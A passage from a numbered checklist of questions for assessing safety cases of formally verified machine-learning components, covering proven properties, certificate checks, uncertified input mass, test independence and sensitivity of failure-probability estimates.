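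2. **Which failures does the proven property exclude?** The developers should be able to name a dangerous output that would be impossible if the property and its assumptions held.
3. **Does the formula state the intended property?** Check the norm, the units, the domain and the inputs that stay fixed, and try the formula on simple functions with known answers.
4. **Who has checked the certificate, and for which program?** The check should be independent of the solver and cover the installed weights, number format and input scaling.
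5. **Why should the true answer behave as assumed between the trusted inputs?** Look for a physical reason, and try to find a counterexample. A large set of recordings without one is weaker support.
6. **Did the developers fix the certified region before they collected the operational sample?** If not, they need a new sample.
7. **How large is the uncertified mass, and at what confidence level?** It must include inputs outside the operating domain, unless another part of the system detects them and responds safely. Consecutive camera frames or stops from a single journey do not count as independent inputs.
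8. **Who estimated the doubt, and when?** Ask for a separate figure for each assumption, with reasons, recorded before the tests.
9. **Could the tests have revealed an error in the proof?** Compare the origins of the specification, the trusted answers and the oracle. Any doubt they share stays in the bound at its full size, however long the tests last.
10. **Does the claim survive less favourable numbers?** Repeat the calculation with ten times the doubt and with a plausible change in the operational profile. If the pfd then exceeds its target, the safety case depends on that number and needs better evidence for it.
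11. **Which changes invalidate the argument?** The safety case should list them, including retraining, a new sensor, a new compiler and a new route, and name the person who has to repeat the affected steps.
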